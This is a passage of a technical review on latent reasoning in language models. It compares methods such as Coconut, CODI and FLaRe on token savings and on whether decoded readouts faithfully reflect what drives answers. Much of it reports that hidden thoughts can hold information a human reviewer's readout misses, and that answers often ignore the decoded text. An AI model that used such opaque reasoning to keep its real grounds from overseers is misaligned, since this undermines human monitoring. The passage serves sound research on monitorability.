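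Soft Thinking has results at that scale. Because it needs a pass for every soft token, any time it saves comes from shorter chains. Zhang and colleagues report these reductions in length compared with ordinary sampling:

| Model | Mathematics and science | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 11.6% | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 22.4% | 19.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 17.9% | 16.3% |

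These figures cover only the problems that each method solved, which can distort the comparison. On AIME 2024, adding the Cold Stop rule to Soft Thinking shortened QwQ-32B's chains by 12% on average over all problems. But the average over solved problems rose by 12%, because the model now also solved harder problems that need longer chains. Wrong answers also take time and compute, so the average over all problems is the better measure.

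Greedy decoding saved even more on the programming problems, between 22% and 39%, but its accuracy fell by 2.5 to 10.5 points. Soft Thinking behaves much like greedy decoding, which may explain part of its savings on these problems. The similarity explains less of the savings in mathematics and science, where greedy decoding lengthened one model's chains and shortened the others' by less than 8%.

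Xu and colleagues, who developed ThinkRouter, counted all answers and found smaller savings for Soft Thinking on most models. The table shows the reduction in length on AIME and GPQA Diamond, where ordinary chains averaged between 9,600 and 15,400 tokens:

| Model | Soft Thinking | ThinkRouter |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.8% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.2% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.4% | 6.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 50.0% | 15.6% |

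Soft Thinking halved the length of gpt-oss-20b's output but lowered its accuracy by 1.9 points. ThinkRouter was 11.9 points more accurate than ordinary sampling on the same model. On programming problems, ThinkRouter saved between 1.5% and 8.2%.

Designs that replace whole stretches of text could in principle save more, but *Token Assorted* reports only moderate savings. Averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks, its method used 21% fewer tokens with a 1B model, 20% with 3B and 10% with 8B. On GSM8K, the savings were between 5% and 8%. In training, Su and colleagues replaced at most 256 text tokens with 16 codes, so the codes themselves save at most 240 tokens. That is about 37% of a 650-token solution but only 2% of a 12,000-token one. To save more, a builder would have to train the model to replace longer stretches of text.

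Su and colleagues' largest reduction was on a maze puzzle, where responses shrank from 1,312 tokens to 375. Compression can't be the main reason if codes could replace at most 256 tokens here too, as their description suggests. Even a model that gave only the solution, without reasoning, averaged 645 tokens. The model with codes probably wrote shorter searches or found more direct routes.

SpiralThinker probably saves little time on equations. A written step on GSM8K takes about seven passes, and SpiralThinker runs five rounds for each hidden step. The saving should be larger when the hidden steps are long sentences.

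A few designs achieved larger reductions in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. SELR cut the output of Qwen2.5-VL-7B by more than 80% with no loss of average accuracy, but the tests used image questions for which the original model wrote only about 80 tokens. Discrete Latent Reasoning achieved a tenfold reduction on MATH-500 but lost a lot of accuracy.

The 6.9-fold speedup of LOTUS is unlikely to hold for chains of thousands of tokens. With thousands of latent positions in every round, the extra positions would start to add noticeable time, even on a GPU that handles one question at a time.

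## Testing how much of the reasoning the decoded text recovers

Decoding takes time, so it is only worthwhile if the text contains the reasoning. Most tests of this use arithmetic, where a program can search the text for the numbers in a known solution. It is harder to determine what else a latent thought contains.

### Searching for a known solution

Dilgren and Wiegreffe measured how much of the reasoning the decoded text recovers in Coconut and CODI. Their program works backward from the final answer, searching the ten most probable tokens at each position for the numbers in a known solution, and ignores operators.

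For Coconut on GPT-2, the program found the reference solution in 54% of the problems the model answered correctly. Many problems have several valid solutions, and accepting any solution from a larger collection raised this to 65%. It rose to 93% when numbers stated in the question no longer had to appear in the lists. This allowance made a bigger difference for CODI and for Coconut on Llama 1B, whose thoughts mostly show results and not the numbers that went into them. For these models, it raised the rate from 8–17% to 65–71%.

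The allowance is reasonable, since a reviewer has the question too, but it makes it easier for the search to succeed. In one problem, Terry eats 2 yogurts a day, 4 yogurts cost $5, and the task is to find how much he spends in 30 days. The solution is 2 × 30 = 60, 60 / 4 = 15, 15 × 5 = 75. CODI's lists contain 60 and then 15, and its answer is 75, so the search succeeds. But it would also succeed for 30 / 2 = 15, 15 × 5 = 75, which reaches the right answer through a meaningless calculation.

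As a control, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for five solutions taken from other problems with the same number of steps. They found at least one of the five in only 2% to 8% of cases, so the lists are not so long that they contain everything. This control is fairly easy to pass, though, because solutions to other problems usually end in a different number, and the program stops searching at once if the final answer isn't in the list. A harder control would use false solutions like Terry's, which combine the numbers in the question and end in the right answer.

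Recovery drops quickly as solutions get longer. With the question's numbers allowed, recovery on GPT-2 fell from 99% for two-step solutions to 38% for five-step solutions with Coconut, and from 85% to 20% with CODI. Little of Coconut's drop comes from five-step solutions having four intermediate results to find instead of one. If each result turned up 99% of the time independently, all four would turn up 96% of the time.

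The search itself causes some of the failures. In a problem about crabs, Coconut seems to have added 36, 46 and 40 in one step, while every listed solution took two. Numbers that take several tokens also cause failures. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore regard their rates as a lower bound, but some of the successes may be false, since a meaningless route can pass.

The program still found a correct solution for 24% to 36% of the problems that the models answered wrongly. It could not have found many more, because the right answer was in the top ten at the answer position for only about half of these problems.

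A search for the correct solution can succeed even when the model gets the problem wrong, which can mislead a reviewer. In one problem, Bailey receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100, and the model must work out how much she started with. The correct solution is 5 × 8 = 40, then 100 − 40 = 60, and a search for it succeeds because all of these numbers are available. But Coconut answered 140, apparently because it added the 40 instead of subtracting it. At the answer position, 140 ranked first and 60 ranked sixth.

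### Finding a solution without knowing it

A reviewer usually has no reference solution, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe also built a method that works forward without one. For each latent thought, it takes the highest-ranked whole number as the result of a step. It then lists the ways to calculate that number from the question's numbers, earlier results and nearby tokens. To choose among these calculations, it edits the question and checks whether the result changes as it would under each one.

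In one problem, Ali has 22 medals, Izzy has 5 fewer, and together they have a tenth of all the medals given out. One of CODI's thoughts projects to 17, which could be 22 − 5 or 5 + 22 − 10. Edits to the question separate the two:

| Edit | 22 − 5 predicts | 5 + 22 − 10 predicts | Top number after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 16 | 18 | 16 |
| 10 becomes 20 | 17 | 7 | 17 |

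The wrong candidate also predicts the result of the first edit, so passing one edit proves little. For Coconut on GPT-2, the method found a complete solution in 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three edits, 84% when it had to pass two, and 67% when it had to pass all three. The 67% figure may be too low, because a model can make a new mistake on an edited question. For example, when the question was edited so that Izzy had 6 fewer medals, CODI correctly got 16 but then seems to have added 22 and 16 to get 40 instead of 38.

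For wrong answers, the rate was up to 62 points lower. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that the model skips steps in these cases, which makes it more likely to miscalculate. A reviewer will therefore often get no explanation of a wrong answer, though a missing explanation is a useful warning.

Success also depends on the model. Moving Coconut from GPT-2 to Llama 1B lowered the share of verified solutions by up to 49 percentage points, while the same move changed CODI's share by at most 8. A readability result from a small model may therefore not carry over to a larger one, even with the same training method.

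The method needs problems with a short list of possible operations and results that are single tokens. The numbers must also differ from one another, or the program can't identify which one to edit. Only 460 of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems qualified. In a logic puzzle where every step ends in "true" or "false", many steps would have the same result, so the edits could not distinguish between them.

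### FLaRe's reading test

Ouali and colleagues used a stricter criterion to compare designs. Every intermediate result of the reference solution has to appear in the readout, in the right order. They tested Llama 1B models on all the GSM8K test questions, including those the models got wrong:

| Model | How they read the thoughts | All results in order |
|---|---|---|
| FLaRe | Trained decoder | 48.6% |
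| CODI | Top token from the output head | 38.5% |
| Coconut | Top token from the output head | 19.1% |
| PCCoT | Top token from the output head | 7.8% |
| Model that answers without reasoning, with six pauses | Top token from the output head | 3.8% |

Random numbers passed the test at most 0.3% of the time. The model with pauses is a more informative control because it shows how often the results appear when a model has extra positions but no latent thoughts. PCCoT solves 54.1% of the problems but is only four points above the pause model on this test.

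The table doesn't show that FLaRe's thoughts contain more of the reasoning than CODI's, because the decoders are so different. FLaRe's decoder can write out a whole solution, while the output head used for CODI gives one token per thought. But the scoring was stricter for FLaRe, which had to produce exact values, while the other models only had to match the first token of a number. The output head can't simply read FLaRe's codes, because they have a different format from the model's hidden states. A fairer comparison would train the same kind of decoder for each design.

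The reading method can matter as much as the model. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's backward search found a solution in at least 65% of the correct answers from a Coconut model they had trained. Ouali and colleagues used the same model, but their reading method succeeded on 19.1% of all questions. The model answers 36.0% of the questions correctly, so even if every success came from a correct answer, the method would have succeeded on 53% of the correct answers.

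### How much the text could leave out

These tests search the thoughts for a known solution, so they can't detect anything that is not part of one. Even the ten-token lists leave out a varying share of the probability. For three of Dilgren and Wiegreffe's four models, the top ten tokens hold at least 90% of the probability on a typical problem, but for CODI on Llama, reaching 90% takes the top 5,000.

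The vector itself has room for far more. A hidden state in Llama 1B consists of 2,048 numbers. If each takes 16 bits, the capacities of one vector and one token from Llama's vocabulary of 128,256 are

$$2{,}048 \times 16 = 32{,}768 \text{ bits} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \log_2 128{,}256 \approx 17 \text{ bits}$$

One latent thought could therefore hold at most about 1,900 tokens' worth of information. A model may use less, because this calculation counts two vectors as different messages even if they differ only in the last bit of one number, which the model may be unable to detect.

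*Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026), which proposes passing the outputs of software tools to AI agents as vectors, gives a more flexible formula for the capacity of $m$ vectors:

$$C = m\, d_{\text{eff}} \log_2 B$$

Here $d_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of coordinates that can carry information independently, and $B$ is the number of values that the reader can distinguish in each. If only 100 coordinates are independent and each has four distinguishable values, one vector holds 200 bits, or about 12 tokens. Chen and colleagues similarly count only the reliable bits in each dimension. This estimate depends almost entirely on these assumptions, and a model may not learn to use the available capacity.

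*Lapras* (2026), on latent reasoning about time series, calculates an effective number of candidate tokens, $2^{H}$, where $H$ is the average entropy of the projected probabilities in bits. For probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, it is about 2.2. This number measures how spread out the probabilities are, not how much of the reasoning the decoded text recovers. A vector can project almost entirely to one token, with an effective number close to 1, and still carry other information that later layers use.

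A readout that matches the written steps well may still be incomplete. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that a vocabulary probe had a top-token accuracy of 38%, which is better than chance. It also finds that latent and written reasoning have similar internal geometry, and concludes that latent vectors are "faithful, compressed encodings" of the reasoning. The results suggest that the vectors contain some of the written reasoning, but they don't show what else the vectors contain or whether the answer depends on it.

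### Turning the text back into a thought

A round-trip test checks whether the text leaves out anything the model needs. A decoder $D$ turns the thought $z$ into text, an encoder $E$ turns the text into a new thought, and the model continues from the new thought instead of the original:

$$z \;\rightarrow\; r = D(z) \;\rightarrow\; z' = E(r)$$

If accuracy stays the same, the text contained enough to maintain it. If accuracy drops, either the text left something out or the encoder failed to restore it. To tell which, a builder can decode and re-encode thoughts that were encoded from known text, where any loss comes from the encoder and decoder.

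The builder should also compare answers problem by problem, because a decoder might correct some thoughts and damage others, leaving the average accuracy unchanged. FLaRe would be convenient to test this way because it already has an encoder and a decoder.

The closest published comparison is by Hwang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Predict Sentence by Sentence*. They trained GPT-2 to predict a vector for the next sentence of a solution instead of the next token. At run time, the model can feed that vector straight back, or a decoder can write it out as a sentence, which an encoder then turns into the next input. Hwang and colleagues tried vectors that represent a sentence by itself and vectors that predict it from the question and earlier steps. Accuracy, in percent, was as follows:

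| Task | Sentence vectors, with text step | Sentence vectors, no text step | Context vectors, with text step | Context vectors, no text step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (ProsQA) | 83.6 | 86.0 | 91.4 | 92.6 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 28.5 | 27.5 | 35.2 | 37.0 |
| Arithmetic (GSM8K) | 38.9 | 29.6 | 39.0 | 37.4 |
| Planning (Blocksworld) | 32.9 | 30.8 | 70.0 | 70.5 |

Going through text lowered scores by at most 2.4 points here and sometimes raised them a lot. In another version, which kept the context vectors close to the sentence vectors, it lowered the score on the planning task by 4.5 points. The vectors therefore don't seem to hold much useful information that the text lacks.

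The comparison favors the text step, however. The model was trained on vectors the encoder made from correct sentences, and the text step produces vectors of the same kind. Without that step, the model works from its own slightly inaccurate predictions. The encoder for context vectors also reads the question and earlier steps, so it could restore information the decoded sentence left out. The encoder for sentence vectors can't do this, but that version did worse on the planning task than a model with no reasoning (36.8%), so there was little useful reasoning for decoding to lose on that task.

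Random noise in the vectors also did less damage when the model used the text step. Hwang and colleagues explain that decoding filters out small errors before they build up, which may be why the text step helps so much in arithmetic. But the model may then reason differently with and without text, so equal accuracy doesn't prove that the sentences describe what it does when it skips the text step.

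An example from Hwang and colleagues shows how a readable chain can miss the reason for an answer. The model was asked why a hungry person would go fishing, with options that included having fun and catching fish. It chose catching fish, but the decoded steps only described fishing as a common activity for people who enjoy the outdoors and a recreation that people engage in for fun. When Hwang and colleagues decoded the model's middle layers, they found a better reason: "The act of catching fish provides a direct source of food." That sentence never appeared in the thoughts that the model passed on. GPT-4o also rated the decoded chains lower than written reasoning, especially for soundness.

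Building the text step into the model raised the average compute on the planning task from 28.6 to 52.3 billion operations per problem, close to the 58.7 billion for written reasoning. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) also builds in a text step, in which the model writes each thought in words and a small network compresses the words into the next state. But later positions can still attend to earlier hidden states, so information can also reach them without passing through the text.

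Seddik and Fard (2026), in *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?*, test the opposite substitution. They remove written reasoning from the context, put latent thoughts $T$ in its place, and measure how much the model's predictions for the rest of the output change. The share of the reasoning that the thoughts recover is

$$R(T) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{KL}(T)}{\mathrm{KL}(\varnothing)}$$

where KL measures the change in the predictions and $\varnothing$ means that nothing replaces the text. A score of 1 means that the thoughts work as well as the text, and 0 means that they are no better than leaving it out. As controls, Seddik and Fard used a random vector and the thoughts for a different question.

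CODI and SIM-CoT recovered most of the written reasoning and beat both controls. SIM-CoT beat the controls by less than CODI did, even though its training ties each thought to a written step. Soft Thinking did about as well with thoughts from another question, which suggests that what it recovered was not specific to the problem. A high score means the thoughts can replace the text, but they could also contain much more than the text.

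### Rebuilding the question instead of the reasoning

In *Can Test-Time Reconstruction Close the Loop on Latent Reasoning?*, Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2026) compare the thoughts with the question, which is always available. Their method, ReLAT, has a model produce 16 soft tokens from the question and then predict the question's words from those tokens. Before each answer, ReLAT adjusts a small set of temporary weights 16 times to improve these predictions. The model then answers, and ReLAT discards the changes.

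With Qwen3-8B, ReLAT solved 19 of the 30 problems from AIME 2025. A control model trained to predict the question without passing through the soft tokens solved 15. On GPQA Diamond, ReLAT scored 48.0% and the control scored 40.4%. Routing the question through the latent thoughts therefore seems to help, but ReLAT took 1,168 seconds per problem on AIME 2024, compared with 434 for the unmodified model.

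A perfect copy of the question would pass ReLAT's reconstruction check, so the check doesn't test whether the thoughts contain any reasoning. Yuan and colleagues call reconstruction a necessary check that can't guarantee correct reasoning. "Necessary" seems too strong, since a good thought can leave out irrelevant details. Seddik and Fard require thoughts to omit such details. In their example, a question about whether 13 is prime also mentions who wrote *Hamlet*, and a good thought should drop that. ReLAT also produces its final answer from the question and the adjusted weights, without the soft tokens it checked.

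Reconstruction could still catch errors in which the model leaves out a detail of the problem. In the earlier problem about mugs, if a decoder can't recover from the thoughts that seven were broken, the model may not have subtracted them.

### Where a decoder can get its text

A decoder can write a correct step without having read it from the latent thought. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested LIT and Patchscopes, which use a language model to describe another model's internal activations. For example, the model under study reads a text about a country, and the tool has to name the country's currency from the activations. LIT averaged 64% on six such tasks with Llama 8B, and the same language model also averaged 64% when it received the original text and no activations. Success on these tasks therefore doesn't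 show that the tool recovered anything from the activations beyond what was in the text.

The equivalent control for latent reasoning is to give the decoder the question alone, then the question with a thought from another problem. Hiding the question, as SELR does, isn't enough if the decoder can recover it from the thought. Li and colleagues trained a model to rebuild the input text from the activations, then had Llama answer from the rebuilt text. This method beat LIT on four of the six tasks and scored within eight points of it on the other two.

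To check whether a decoder for latent thoughts does the reasoning itself, a builder could train the same kind of decoder on vectors that encode the question but not its solution. If this second decoder writes the steps equally well, the first is probably doing the reasoning. The pause control from FLaRe's reading test doesn't settle the question, because Ouali and colleagues read it through the output head rather than FLaRe's decoder.

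A decoder can also fill gaps with whatever is most plausible. Li and colleagues trained a model on biographies of invented people and asked the tools about them. LIT named the right country 72% of the time when a person's name hinted at it, and 3% of the time after they shuffled the facts so that names no longer helped. They also trained a decoder on facts about invented people that the model under study had never seen. LIT still produced those facts 12% to 45% of the time, though they could not have come from the activations. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so guessing may explain the lowest of these scores.

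Giving a decoder random vectors or thoughts from other problems shows how much of its text doesn't depend on the thought being decoded. A builder could also teach the reasoning model, but not the decoder, an unusual fact, such as that a week has nine days in some fictional country. For a problem about the number of days in five weeks there, a decoded step of 5 × 9 = 45 must draw on the thought, while 5 × 7 = 35 suggests that the decoder used its own knowledge.

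Generous scoring can make a poor decoder look good. Patchscopes produces one output for each layer of the decoder and gets credit if any of them contains the answer. With the shuffled facts, it found the right sport 24% of the time and the right board game 27%, but the right drink only 1%. Li and colleagues think this is because there are few common sports and games. Vocabulary projection has the same problem with many positions. Ten tokens at each of six positions give a search 60 chances to find a number, and the top five tokens at each of LOTUS's 150 positions give it 750. A useful control is to search for the solution in the thoughts from a different problem, with the same number of tokens and the same allowance for numbers in the question. If the solution turns up there almost as often as in the thoughts from its own problem, the search is too generous.

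## Testing whether the answer follows the decoded text

A readout can contain every step of a correct solution even if the model reached its answer some other way. To find out whether it did, a tester has to change the latent thoughts and check whether and how the answer changes.

Checking only whether the text and the answer agree is a much weaker test. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate the agreement between SELR's decoded text and the model's answer from 0 to 1. The ratings averaged about 0.5 for correct answers and 0.26 for wrong ones, which they take as evidence that the text reflects genuine reasoning. But a decoder that did not use the latent thoughts and always wrote a correct solution would produce a similar gap, because its text would agree with the model's answer only when that answer was correct.

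### Removing the thoughts

The simplest intervention is to remove latent thoughts. Dilgren and Wiegreffe stopped latent reasoning after zero to five of the usual six thoughts and recorded how many the model needed before its answer stopped changing. On ProsQA and PrOntoQA, two sets of logic puzzles, Coconut and CODI rarely needed any, while models that write out their reasoning needed 47% to 98% of it.

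Yet Coconut on GPT-2 solves 98% of ProsQA, compared with 76% for a model trained to answer directly. The difference could come from training, because Coconut learns from written solutions and the direct model never sees them. Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues, in *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, introduced a fairer comparison, in which one model learns to answer directly, after written reasoning or after latent reasoning. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained such models and measured how many percentage points latent reasoning added over direct answers:

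| Model | GSM8K-Aug | PrOntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | −0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Coconut, Llama 1B | +0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CODI, GPT-2 | +5.9 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| CODI, Llama 1B | −2.4 | 0.0 | −0.4 |

The advantage on the puzzles disappears, so it probably came from training. Even in arithmetic, latent reasoning clearly helped only one of the four models. Cywinski and colleagues got a better result for CODI on Llama 1B, where latent reasoning raised GSM8K accuracy from 36.7% to 41.6%. They used different training data, which may explain the difference.

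Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, removed the thoughts from models that had not learned to answer without them. They also built two variants of Coconut. The pause model has the same curriculum and the same number of extra positions, but it receives fixed, learned vectors there instead of its own hidden states. The other variant keeps the hidden states but mixes up the stages of the curriculum. The table shows arithmetic accuracy in percent:

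| Model | GPT-2 | GPT-2, thoughts removed | Llama 1B | Llama 1B, thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 35.7 | 7.7 | 33.2 | 12.1 |
| CODI | 41.8 | 25.6 | 44.6 | 23.5 |
| Pause model | 26.4 | 21.4 | 26.8 | 3.9 |
| Coconut, mixed curriculum | 30.8 | 39.1 | 51.7 | 49.4 |

On ProsQA, removing the thoughts changed the accuracy of Coconut and CODI by at most 0.2 points.

The drops in arithmetic accuracy when the thoughts are removed overstate how much the thoughts matter. Without its thoughts, Coconut on GPT-2 scores 7.7%, well below the 17% to 19% of a GPT-2 model trained to answer directly, so some of the loss must come from testing the model in a situation it never trained for. The pause model on Llama also collapses, although the vectors it loses are the same for every question. It may need the extra positions to process the question, but the vectors can't have held any reasoning.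 On GPT-2, the model with the mixed curriculum even improves without its thoughts, perhaps because it also trained on written steps and writes them out instead.

When testers alter a model's latent thoughts to see whether its answer changes, the kind of alteration matters. *CALR* (2026) separates changes that affect only the content, such as swapping in another problem's thoughts, from those that disrupt the format, such as inserting random vectors or deleting the thoughts. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), on latent reasoning in chess, compares six conditions because an effect that appears under only one kind of damage may be a side effect of that damage.

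Ouali and colleagues tried several replacements on FLaRe, with these accuracies on GSM8K:

| Thought the model receives | Before the second training stage | Finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 55.3% | 59.1% |
| The average thought | 47.4% | 47.3% |
| None | 40.6% | 39.3% |
| Another question's | 5.9% | 21.6% |

The average thought has the right format but no information about the question, so the content of the finished model's thoughts adds about 12 points. The 8-point difference between using an average thought and using none probably has more to do with format. Substituting a thought from another question lowers the score the most, which suggests that the model follows whatever thought it is given and is a good sign for faithfulness.

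*Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) reports almost the opposite for two models that reason about images. Replacing their latent thoughts with noise or with one identical vector barely changed the answers. Accuracy fell sharply only when the replacement values were close to zero, which made one version of a model repeat itself. Someone who tested only near-zero values might have concluded that the thoughts were essential.

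To test which thoughts matter, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, set single thoughts to zero in Coconut and CODI models. In several models, this changed 10% to 20% or more of GSM8K answers, but it mostly changed under 10% of answers to common-sense questions. They also measured how changing one thought affects the predictions the model would make at later ones. In written reasoning, each step mainly influenced the next, but in latent reasoning the influence often skipped steps. In Coconut, it frequently went straight from an early thought to the last. A readout that lists the steps in order can therefore wrongly suggest that each step depends on the one before it.

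An unchanged answer after removal also doesn't prove that the thoughts had no influence, because a model may use its thoughts when it has them and reach the same answer another way when it doesn't.

### Comparing with a matched control

Finding intermediate results in a model's latent thoughts doesn't prove that the model calculates by feeding those thoughts back. Aswal and colleagues tested this inference with matched controls. The pause model is trained like Coconut but lacks the feedback, so feedback alone can't explain any pattern that appears in both models.

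In arithmetic on GPT-2, tokens projected from the pause model matched an intermediate result of the written solution more often than CODI's did, although CODI was 15 points more accurate. Shen and colleagues noticed that CODI alternated between results and apparent filler, but Coconut and even a GPT-2 model trained only on written reasoning showed the same alternation, and CODI itself did not show it on Llama 1B. On ProsQA, the pause model reproduced the pattern that Hao and colleagues interpreted as a search along several paths. Mixing up the curriculum reversed this pattern on GPT-2, even though the feedback remained.

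Bayes' rule shows why this undercuts the inference from readability to mechanism:

$$\frac{P(\text{feedback does the work} \mid \text{readable})}{P(\text{it doesn't} \mid \text{readable})} = \frac{P(\text{readable} \mid \text{feedback does the work})}{P(\text{readable} \mid \text{it doesn't})} \times \text{prior odds}$$

If readable results are equally common with and without feedback, the first fraction on the right is 1, and finding them is not evidence for or against the mechanism.

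However, the control doesn't rule out that the readable results are used. The pause model also computes at its extra positions and can use those results in its answer through attention. A readable 40 could therefore affect the answer in both models.

The comparison also casts doubt on the pause control in FLaRe's reading test, because the pause model had trained only on answers. A pause model that had also trained on written solutions would be a stronger control.

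### Swapping thoughts between twin questions

The twin test by Ouali and colleagues checks whether the answer follows a particular thought. They change one number in a question to make a twin with a different answer. For example, the original question says that Ann is 9 and her brother is twice her age, and asks how old he will be in 3 years. The answer is 21. In the twin, Ann is 8, so the answer is 19. They run the model on the twin and save its thought, then give the model the original question with the saved thought in place of its own. The model followed the thought if it answers 19, but if it answers 21, it worked from the question or had some other way to reach the original answer.

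The table gives results in percent for 824 pairs, all with Llama 1B models. The last column includes only pairs in which the model answers both questions correctly without a swap.

| Model | Follows the thought | Keeps the original answer | Gives another answer | Follows, both questions solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit chain of thought | 97.2 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 99.9 |
| Coconut | 7.3 | 29.5 | 63.2 | 19.2 |
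| PCCoT | 27.7 | 20.8 | 51.6 | 62.3 |
| CODI | 31.8 | 19.8 | 48.4 | 68.4 |
| FLaRe, before the second stage | 39.7 | 8.7 | 51.6 | 91.4 |
| FLaRe, finished | 37.3 | 15.0 | 47.7 | 76.1 |

The first column makes latent reasoning look worse than it is, because the explicit model receives the twin's correct solution, while each latent model receives its own thought for the twin, which is often wrong. When FLaRe gave a third answer, it had almost always got the twin wrong without a swap too. The last column is fairer, but it leaves out at least half of the pairs for every latent model, presumably the harder ones. Even on the remaining pairs, Coconut's answer followed the thought less than a fifth of the time.

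So far this concerns the thought, and a reviewer sees only the text. Ouali and colleagues therefore also decoded the swapped thoughts, for pairs in which the edit changes an intermediate result:

| Model | Text shows the twin's values | Answer follows the twin | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 44.7% | 8.9% | 6.4% |
| PCCoT | 32.7% | 34.9% | 13.5% |
| CODI | 24.8% | 40.3% | 16.1% |
| FLaRe, before the second stage | 81.0% | 44.1% | 40.5% |
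| FLaRe, finished | 81.5% | 44.1% | 41.8% |

When FLaRe's answer follows the twin, the decoded text shows the twin's values more than 90% of the time. For CODI the figure is only 40%, so its answers often follow something in the thought that the readout misses. As in the reading test, part of FLaRe's advantage comes from its trained decoder. Coconut's decoded text often shows the twin's values, but its answers rarely follow them.

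A reviewer starts from the text, though, and needs to know how often the answer follows a value shown there. For the finished FLaRe model, that is 41.8 out of 81.5, or about half. Many of the remaining cases may still be faithful, because Ouali and colleagues found that the twin's thought usually went wrong after that value, and the text might show that mistake too. Comparing the model's answer with the last number in the decoded text would give a more direct score.

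The effect of a swap also depends on its position. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) reports swaps between pairs of short sequential problems that differ in one intermediate state. Swapping the model's internal state at the marker that opens latent reasoning changed the answer to the other problem's in 90.1% of cases. The rate was 71.5% at the second latent thought, 0.5% at the fifth and zero at the sixth. The model seems to have worked out the intermediate state before its first latent thought. If that state were still readable at the sixth, the decoded text would be correct, but the answer would not depend on it.

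### Changing one value inside a thought

Swapping a whole thought can change the text and the answer through different parts of the vector. A more informative test is to change one decoded value and check whether the answer changes as arithmetic predicts. Cywinski and colleagues came close to this with a CODI model on Llama 1B. They filled 20 three-step question templates with numbers from 1 to 10. In one template, a team has 3 members and recruits 5 more, and then each member recruits 2 people. The steps are 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16 and 8 + 16 = 24. Vocabulary projection showed the first intermediate result at the third latent vector and the second at the fifth.

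The researchers then overwrote these vectors with averages from other problems. Accuracy didn't change when those problems had the same intermediate result, but it fell when they had a different one. At the other positions, neither kind of average changed accuracy.

Replacing the fifth vector with one from problems whose second result is 20 should change the answer to the team question from 24 to 28. Across the templates, the predicted answer appeared much more often after this kind of replacement than after a random one, but still not very often. Cywinski and colleagues attribute this to changing only one vector while the question still supports the original answer.

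To test how much the thoughts can do alone, the researchers averaged away the specific numbers in the question but kept its structure. The model then almost never answered correctly. Restoring its original thoughts raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% normally. The rest of the accuracy depends on the numbers in the question. Thoughts from other problems with the same intermediate results worked equally well, so those results seem to be most of what the thoughts contribute. This is good evidence that the readout is accurate, at least for problems with a fixed structure and small numbers.

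Aswal and colleagues ran a related test in the other direction. They ran the model on a question with a different answer, restored the original internal states at chosen positions, and measured how much of the original output came back:

$$\text{recovery of the output} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\text{original output} \,\|\, \text{output after restoring})}{\mathrm{KL}(\text{original output} \,\|\, \text{output before restoring})}$$

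For arithmetic on GPT-2, restoring all the thoughts together recovered most of the output in both Coconut and CODI. On Llama 1B, this still worked for CODI but had almost no effect for Coconut. On ProsQA, it recovered none of the output in the GPT-2 models. CODI's thoughts therefore do influence its arithmetic, but matched controls show that readable results are not evidence of this influence.

Steering experiments are weaker evidence because the tester chooses the change for its effect on the answer. In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, small edits that pushed an early thought toward the correct answer changed 21.5% to 24.1% of answers. Removing all the thoughts changed only 10.7%, and transplanting another problem's entire latent sequence changed 2.5%. Transplanting a written chain of thought changed 95.0%. The paper interprets the latent transplants as transferring a reasoning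 plan because 48.3% of them moved the output in the other problem's direction. However, that is about what chance would produce if the only alternative is to move it away.

The gap between steering and transplanting makes sense if the thoughts can affect the answer but usually don't determine it. Aswal and colleagues found a more extreme case on ProsQA. Removing Coconut's thoughts made no difference, but many answers changed when they greatly amplified the few directions in the thoughts that the loss was most sensitive to. Amplifying random directions changed far fewer answers. Judging a readout requires knowing what the thoughts normally do, and an edit optimized to change the answer doesn't show that.

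### How faithfulness changes during training

A model can become more accurate and less faithful at the same time. Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, followed this through training on ProsQA. Each puzzle gives a set of statements such as "every A is a B" and asks which of two categories something belongs to. Jin and colleagues edited 405 puzzles so that the chain of statements led to the other category, and measured how often a model that had been right switched to the new right answer:

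$$\text{responsiveness} = P(\text{right on the edited puzzle} \mid \text{right on the original})$$

For GPT-2 models chosen by validation accuracy, responsiveness was 72.5% with explicit chain of thought, 16.6% with Coconut, 3.8% with CODI and 0.3% with direct answers. On 345 puzzles tested late in Coconut's training, the model got 96.8% right after edits that preserved the answer but only 20.9% after edits that changed it, so difficulty with edited text in general doesn't explain the low responsiveness. The models have presumably learned cues that usually accompany the right category but don't depend on the chain.

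This test limits what a readout could truthfully show, although it doesn't decode anything. If a model keeps its answer after the chain no longer supports it, the chain didn't determine the answer, however clearly the steps appear in the text.

Coconut was more responsive earlier in training. Across the second and third stages of its curriculum, accuracy rose from 72.8% to 90.6% while responsiveness fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. Responsiveness fell most on three-step puzzles, which lose their last written step at the third stage. When Jin and colleagues extended the second stage by six epochs, the fall came six epochs later, which suggests that removing written steps caused it. CODI was almost unresponsive from the start, though Jin and colleagues had to adapt it to ProsQA themselves.

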